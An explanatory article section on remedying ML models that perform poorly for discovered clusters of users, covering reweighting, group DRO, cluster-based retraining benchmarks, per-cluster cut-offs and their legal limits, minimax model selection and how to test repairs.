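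A difference in the mix of cases can itself be unfair. Pfohl and colleagues point out that social conditions contribute to health differences between racial and ethnic groups, and that accurate prediction isn't always the right goal. Patients in the North get wrong predictions almost twice as often as the average patient, whatever the reason. If they have more hospital stays because the region has too few family doctors, holding the number of stays constant removes the effect of that shortage from the comparison. Whether an audit should hold it constant depends on what the hospital is responsible for, which can't be determined from the data.

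## What can be done for the groups that are found?

Sepehri and DiCiccio suggest training a separate model for a badly served cluster or giving its members more weight in training. They test neither remedy, but they say both work better on clusters than on the original groups because clusters are "more data rich". In the six-group example, only 60 people are 70 or over, but the cluster that contains them has 1,060 people.

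### A separate model for each cluster

A shared model mostly learns patterns that hold for the majority. A separate model can learn patterns specific to one cluster, but it has less data, so it is more likely to overfit, meaning that it mistakes chance patterns in its training data for real ones. For a linear regression with *d* inputs trained on *n* people, overfitting raises the average squared error on new people by

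σ² × *d* / (*n* − *d* − 1),

where σ² is the squared error of the best possible linear model. This holds if the inputs follow bell curves. With 50 inputs and the numbers of people from the six-group example, the increase is:

| Training data | People | Increase in squared error |
|---|---|---|
| People aged 70 and over | 60 | 556% |
| The 60+ cluster | 1,060 | 5.0% |
| All six groups | 14,060 | 0.4% |

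A separate model for people over 70 would be useless, but one for the 60+ cluster would be worthwhile if the shared model's poor fit adds more than about 5% to that cluster's squared error.

The calculation assumes that one model suits everyone in the cluster. A separate model for the voice assistant's 15% cluster would have more data but would have to handle two unrelated problems, Scottish accents and a poor microphone.

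Similar results aren't the only reason to train a model on several groups together. Yang, Payani and Naghizadeh (2024), in *Friends in Unexpected Places*, study federated learning, in which organisations such as hospitals train a model together without sharing their data. Each organisation joins the cluster whose model has the lowest value of

γ × error + (1 − γ) × gap between demographic groups,

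both measured on the organisation's own data. With γ = 1, only accuracy matters. With a lower γ, an organisation may do best with partners whose data complement its own, for example because they have more people from a group it rarely sees. With γ = 0, this way of choosing partners reduced the gaps about as well as methods designed to enforce fairness, and sometimes better.

A team can also train a separate model for a group, using everyone's data but emphasising that group. *Subpopulation-specific machine learning prognosis* does this for patients by adding copies of the records of those in the group who had the rarer outcome. The study measured recall, the share of patients with that outcome whom the model identified. The ratio between the best and worst groups' recall improved by 14.8% to 23.9%.

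### Heavier weights in training

Training normally minimises the average loss, so a cluster with a tenth of the people has a tenth of the influence. Giving each of its members a larger weight increases that influence. Suppose a voice assistant has a single setting, the time it waits after someone stops speaking before it answers. The ideal wait is 0.6 seconds for the 9,000 people in cluster A and 1.6 seconds for the 1,000 slower speakers in cluster B. If the loss is the squared distance from the ideal and each person in B has weight *w*, the best setting is

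(9,000 × 0.6 + *w* × 1,000 × 1.6) / (9,000 + *w* × 1,000).

| Weight *w* | Wait | Distance from ideal, A | Distance from ideal, B | Average squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 s | 0.10 s | 0.90 s | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.85 s | 0.25 s | 0.75 s | 0.11 |
| 9 | 1.10 s | 0.50 s | 0.50 s | 0.25 |

With a weight of 1, the assistant constantly interrupts people in B. A weight of 9 gives the two clusters equal influence and nearly halves the distance for B, but it makes the distance for A five times as large. The conflict arises because both clusters share one setting. Two settings would suit everyone, and so would a model that adjusts the wait to how fast a person speaks.

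Many experiments use group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, which sets the weights automatically. During training it keeps increasing the weight of whichever group has the highest loss, to minimise the worst group's loss. In this example, it would settle on a weight of 9.

### Collecting more data

A weight of 9 acts like nine copies of each record, so any chance pattern in those records also counts nine times. Collecting new records avoids this, and doubling the 60+ cluster to 2,120 people would cut the overfitting of its separate model from 5.0% to 2.4%. Copies can still help when a group is simply outnumbered. In *Break Out of a Pigeonhole* (2023), oversampling under-represented users made a recommender's suggestions better and less stereotyped.

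Adding examples or giving existing ones more weight can help a group that is rare in the training data, but not one that *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) calls inherently hard. For such a group, developers need better information about each case, such as the result of another medical test.

### Experiments with discovered clusters

No published experiment seems to have retrained a model on clusters made by merging user groups. The closest evidence comes from image models, where researchers cluster individual images and retrain using the clusters. GEORGE, an early example from Sohoni and colleagues, trains an ordinary model, clusters the images in each class by the model's internal representations, and then trains a new model with group DRO, using the clusters as groups.

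Two standard benchmarks test such methods. In Waterbirds, a model must distinguish water birds from land birds, and 95% of the training pictures show the bird against a matching background. A model can therefore do well by using the background, but it fails on land birds over water and water birds over land. In CelebA, a model must recognise blond hair, and blond men make up only 0.85% of the training photographs.

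Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, compared GEORGE with newer methods and with group DRO trained on the true groups. ExMap clusters heat maps that show which parts of an image influenced the model. Their own method, neural classification trees (NCT), separates the images the model gets right from those it gets wrong and trains a separate output for each set. These are the accuracies for the worst group and on average:

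| Training method | Waterbirds, worst | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.3% | 97.3% | 40.3% | 95.7% |
| GEORGE | 76.2% | 95.7% | 53.7% | 94.6% |
| ExMap | 92.5% | 96.0% | 84.4% | 91.8% |
| NCT | 88.0% | 92.8% | 86.1% | 88.4% |
| Group DRO, true groups | 90.7% | 92.7% | 89.3% | 92.8% |

The newer methods perform nearly as well as training on the true groups. But most of the figures come from earlier papers with somewhat different set-ups, so differences of a few points mean little.

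NCT works because the images a model gets wrong are mostly the ones that break the pattern it relies on. For example, suppose 950 of 1,000 training pictures of birds have a background that matches the bird, and 50 don't. If the model goes by the background 98% of the time, it gets 19 of the 950 wrong and 49 of the 50. The mismatched pictures are 5% of the data but 72% of the errors.

How much a team can improve accuracy for a poorly served group depends heavily on the quality of the clusters. GEORGE's cluster for blond men contained most of them, but they made up only about 14% of it. When Sohoni and colleagues clustered a different model's representations instead, blond men's share rose to 93%, and accuracy for the worst group rose from 53.7% to 87.3%. That model didn't help on the other datasets, so a team can't rely on it everywhere.

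#### The cost for everyone else

In the table, average accuracy falls as accuracy on the worst group improves. On CelebA, the drop from 95.7% to 88.4% with NCT means about 1,460 more errors on the 19,962 test photographs. If blond men make up the same share of the test photographs as of the training data, there are about 170 of them, and the model makes 80 to 100 fewer errors on them. Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how serious the errors are.

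Training a model to do better on a group sometimes lowers its overall performance without helping the group. Sohoni and colleagues also tried GEORGE on photographs of skin lesions, where the model did worst on lesions that doctors could diagnose only with a biopsy. GEORGE barely changed the AUC for these lesions, from 0.875 to 0.876, but lowered the overall AUC from 0.957 to 0.927. Training on the true groups didn't help with these lesions either, which suggests that they are inherently hard to classify.

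#### Simpler alternatives

Some training methods can also improve accuracy for the worst-served group without using clusters. One, CVaR DRO, concentrates training on the cases with the highest loss. In *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025), it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 64.9% to 73.1% and left the average at 90.7%, although its results varied a lot between runs. Another, Just Train Twice, retrains with extra weight on the cases a first model got wrong. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reports that it reached 86.7% for the worst group on Waterbirds, compared with 91.4% for group DRO with the true groups. Just Train Twice still needs some group labels to choose its settings.

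Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested repairs under harder conditions, with little data and very small minority groups. They ran each method that needs group labels once with the true labels and once with labels obtained by clustering heat maps. The clustering worked poorly when the minority groups were tiny or the misleading feature was complex, which is also when a team most needs help finding the groups.

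### Repairing the wrong groups

A performance gap between two groups is not enough reason to retrain on those groups. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a model trained to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. In the training data, most patients with fluid had a pacemaker and most without fluid didn't, so the model learned to use pacemakers as a sign of fluid. This pattern held for 95% of patients of one sex and 80% of the other, which created a gap between the sexes.

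Giving equal weight to the four combinations of pacemaker and fluid makes pacemakers useless as a clue, because the link between pacemakers and fluid then holds for only 50% of patients. Giving men and women equal weight doesn't help, because the training data already contained equal numbers of both. The link still holds for (95% + 80%) / 2 = 87.5% of patients, so pacemakers remain just as useful a clue as before.

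Alloula and colleagues tried four repair methods on this and three similar datasets. In 10 of the 16 experiments, a model repaired using the groups that showed the gap did worse than a model with no repair. The table shows average results for the two methods that change the weights, on test data where the misleading pattern no longer holds. Accuracy is for whichever of the two groups that showed the gap, such as men and women, the model served worse.

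| Groups used for the repair | Accuracy, worse-served group | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| The groups that showed the gap, such as sex | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 points |
| Combinations of misleading feature and outcome | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| The same combinations, also divided by sex or its equivalent | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

Retraining on the groups that showed the gap worked no better than retraining on random groups. Labels for the right groups didn't have to be accurate, though. Accuracy was still 74.1% when half of the labels for the combinations were noisy.

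Merging combines groups by their error rates, so the resulting clusters necessarily show a gap in error rates. A team should therefore look for the cause of the gap before using the clusters as training groups.

### Different thresholds for different clusters

A team can also change the cut-off score for acting on a prediction without changing the model. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) examined a model that detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, and divided the X-rays into 15 clusters with a version of Domino. At the standard cut-off of 0.5, the model caught 47% of true cases overall, but only 10% in a cluster associated with men with a high body mass index.

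The AUC in that cluster was 0.77, so the model usually gave patients with the condition higher scores than patients without it. A lower cut-off would catch more patients with the condition but also cause more false alarms. Changing the cut-off would work less well in a cluster where the AUC was 0.67 and the model flagged 98% of patients. A higher cut-off would reduce the false alarms there, but the model would still often rank patients without the condition above patients with it.

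Setting a new cut-off also requires enough data. If a cluster has 20 true cases and the cut-off catches 16 of them, the measured rate is 80%, but the actual rate could plausibly be 60%.

#### The law on treating groups differently

With separate cut-offs, two people with the same score can get different decisions because they belong to different groups. If the groups are defined by protected attributes, this may be unlawful, even when the aim is to help a badly served group.

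In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers to adjust scores or use different cut-offs on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from using attributes such as race or sex to judge creditworthiness, but it allows statistically sound scoring systems to use age if they don't count old age against an applicant.

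In EU law, treating someone less favourably because of a protected attribute is direct discrimination. A legitimate aim can justify indirect discrimination, but direct discrimination is generally lawful only under specific exceptions, which are broadest for age. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a rule that let insurers use statistics to charge men and women different premiums. The law permits some measures to compensate for disadvantage, but the Court has rejected automatic preference for one sex in hiring. The AI Act's exception for sensitive data wouldn't cover a permanent ethnicity-based cut-off, because the organisation must delete the data once it has corrected the bias.

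Using protected attributes only in training, for example to set weights, is easier to defend than using them in the model's decisions, because the finished model treats people with the same inputs alike. But there is little case law, so a team should take legal advice first. Setting different cut-offs by an unprotected attribute, such as type of phone, avoids direct discrimination but can still discriminate indirectly, as the Dutch student grant rule did.

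### Choosing between candidate models

Developers usually train many versions of a model and launch the one with the best average. They can instead choose the one with the best result for its worst cluster, known as minimax selection. In this invented example, cluster A has 80% of the users and cluster B has 20%:

| Candidate | Error rate, A | Error rate, B | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
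| Model 1 | 5% | 15% | 7.0% | 10 points |
| Model 2 | 7% | 11% | 7.8% | 4 points |
| Model 3 | 12% | 12% | 12.0% | 0 points |

Model 1 has the best average, but minimax selection picks model 2. A team that looked only for the smallest gap would pick model 3, which is worse than model 2 for both clusters. *Predictive Analytics for Retention in Care in an Urban HIV Clinic* reports that choosing the models with the smallest racial disparity lowered average precision by 18% for one prediction task and 22% for another.

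Misztal-Radecka and Indurkhya (2023), in *A bias detection tree approach for detecting disparities*, apply minimax selection to recommenders. They use a decision tree to find combinations of user and item attributes for which a recommender makes unusually large errors. They then choose a model by a method that lets the developer balance the worst case against the average, and they report better recommendations for the badly served combinations. A simple way to balance the two is to minimise a weighted sum of the average error rate and the worst cluster's error rate. The team in the example would then prefer model 1 to model 2 only if it weighted the average more than five times as heavily as the worst cluster.

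The same approach can be used within a single training run to choose which saved version of the model to keep. Sohoni and colleagues found that, for ordinary training on Waterbirds, keeping the version with the highest worst-group accuracy raised that accuracy from 63.3% to 68.8% without changing the training. They used the true groups to choose this version, but GEORGE chooses in the same way using the worst cluster.

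Minimax selection is unreliable when the worst cluster is small, a problem that Delzer and Bender encountered with their tiny minority groups. Suppose 20 candidate models all have a true error rate of 18% in a cluster, and the team tests them on 60 of its members. If the candidates' errors are independent, the lowest measured error rate will typically be about 9%. The team would choose that candidate because of chance and expect about half as many errors as it will really make.

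### Delaying or narrowing the launch

If no repair works in time, the team can launch the model only for the clusters it serves well, even without knowing why it fails for the others. In the six-group example, the developers could use it for everyone under 60 and keep the existing process for the 1,060 older people, who are 7.5% of the users. Bissoto and colleagues similarly recommend that hospitals have specialists review patients from a badly served cluster instead of relying on the model.

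The effect of a delay depends on what people would use in the meantime. If the new model is wrong for 18% of people over 60 and the old one for 25%, delaying the launch harms the people the delay is meant to protect. Excluding a protected group from the launch can also be discriminatory if it denies them a useful service, so the alternative they get has to be comparably good.

### Testing the repaired model

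A repair can seem to work when it has done nothing. In the earlier example, 20 groups all had a true accuracy of 90%, but the worst group typically scored about 82% by chance. If a team tried to repair the model for this group and tested it on new people from the group, the score would probably rise to about 90% even if the repair changed nothing. The team should therefore test both the old and the repaired model on the same new data.

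The final test must also exclude any data used for the repair. A retrained model may have memorised its training cases, and a cut-off or candidate chosen on some data will look better on those data than on others. Bissoto and colleagues followed this rule when they retrained their X-ray model with group DRO. One badly served cluster contained many patients with pacemakers, so they used that cluster as the training group and kept the true pacemaker labels for the final test. Balanced accuracy on pacemaker cases rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. Only 200 test images had pacemaker labels, so the standard error of each figure is about 3 points and the gain could be due to chance. The figures cover only pacemaker cases, so the effect on other patients is unclear.

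#### Groups inside the clusters

A cluster's average can improve while a group inside it gets worse. In this continuation of the six-group example, the developers retrain the model with extra weight on the 60+ cluster and, for simplicity, the new test set has the same numbers of people and the old model makes the same number of errors:

| | People | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|
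| 60–69 | 1,000 | 180 (18.0%) | 130 (13.0%) |
| 70+ | 60 | 15 (25.0%) | 24 (40.0%) |
| **60+ cluster** | 1,060 | 195 (18.4%) | 154 (14.5%) |

Retraining lowered the cluster's error rate by almost 4 points, but the model is now wrong for 40% of the people over 70. The retraining favoured people in their sixties because they make up 94% of the cluster.

The team can detect such harm even in a small group by comparing the two models person by person. Suppose that, among the 60 people aged over 70, the repaired model corrects 3 of the original model's errors but makes 12 new ones. If the repair had made no difference on average, each of these 15 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would have a probability of 0.035. The team would have good reason to investigate, although it would need a stricter cut-off if it checked many groups this way.

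Clusters formed from images need the same check. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) found that clusters of chest X-rays did not match patients' sex, age or ethnicity, so a model that does well on every cluster may still do poorly for some demographic groups. Clusters can also hide how poorly a model serves the worst-off group. After Sohoni and colleagues used GEORGE to retrain a model on CelebA, its accuracy was 70.8% in the worst cluster but only 53.7% in the worst true group.

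The final test should cover the clusters, every original group, and the people whom the old model served well, since the repair may have made the model worse for them. The team should also run the merging algorithm again on the repaired model's results, because the groups it serves worst may have changed.
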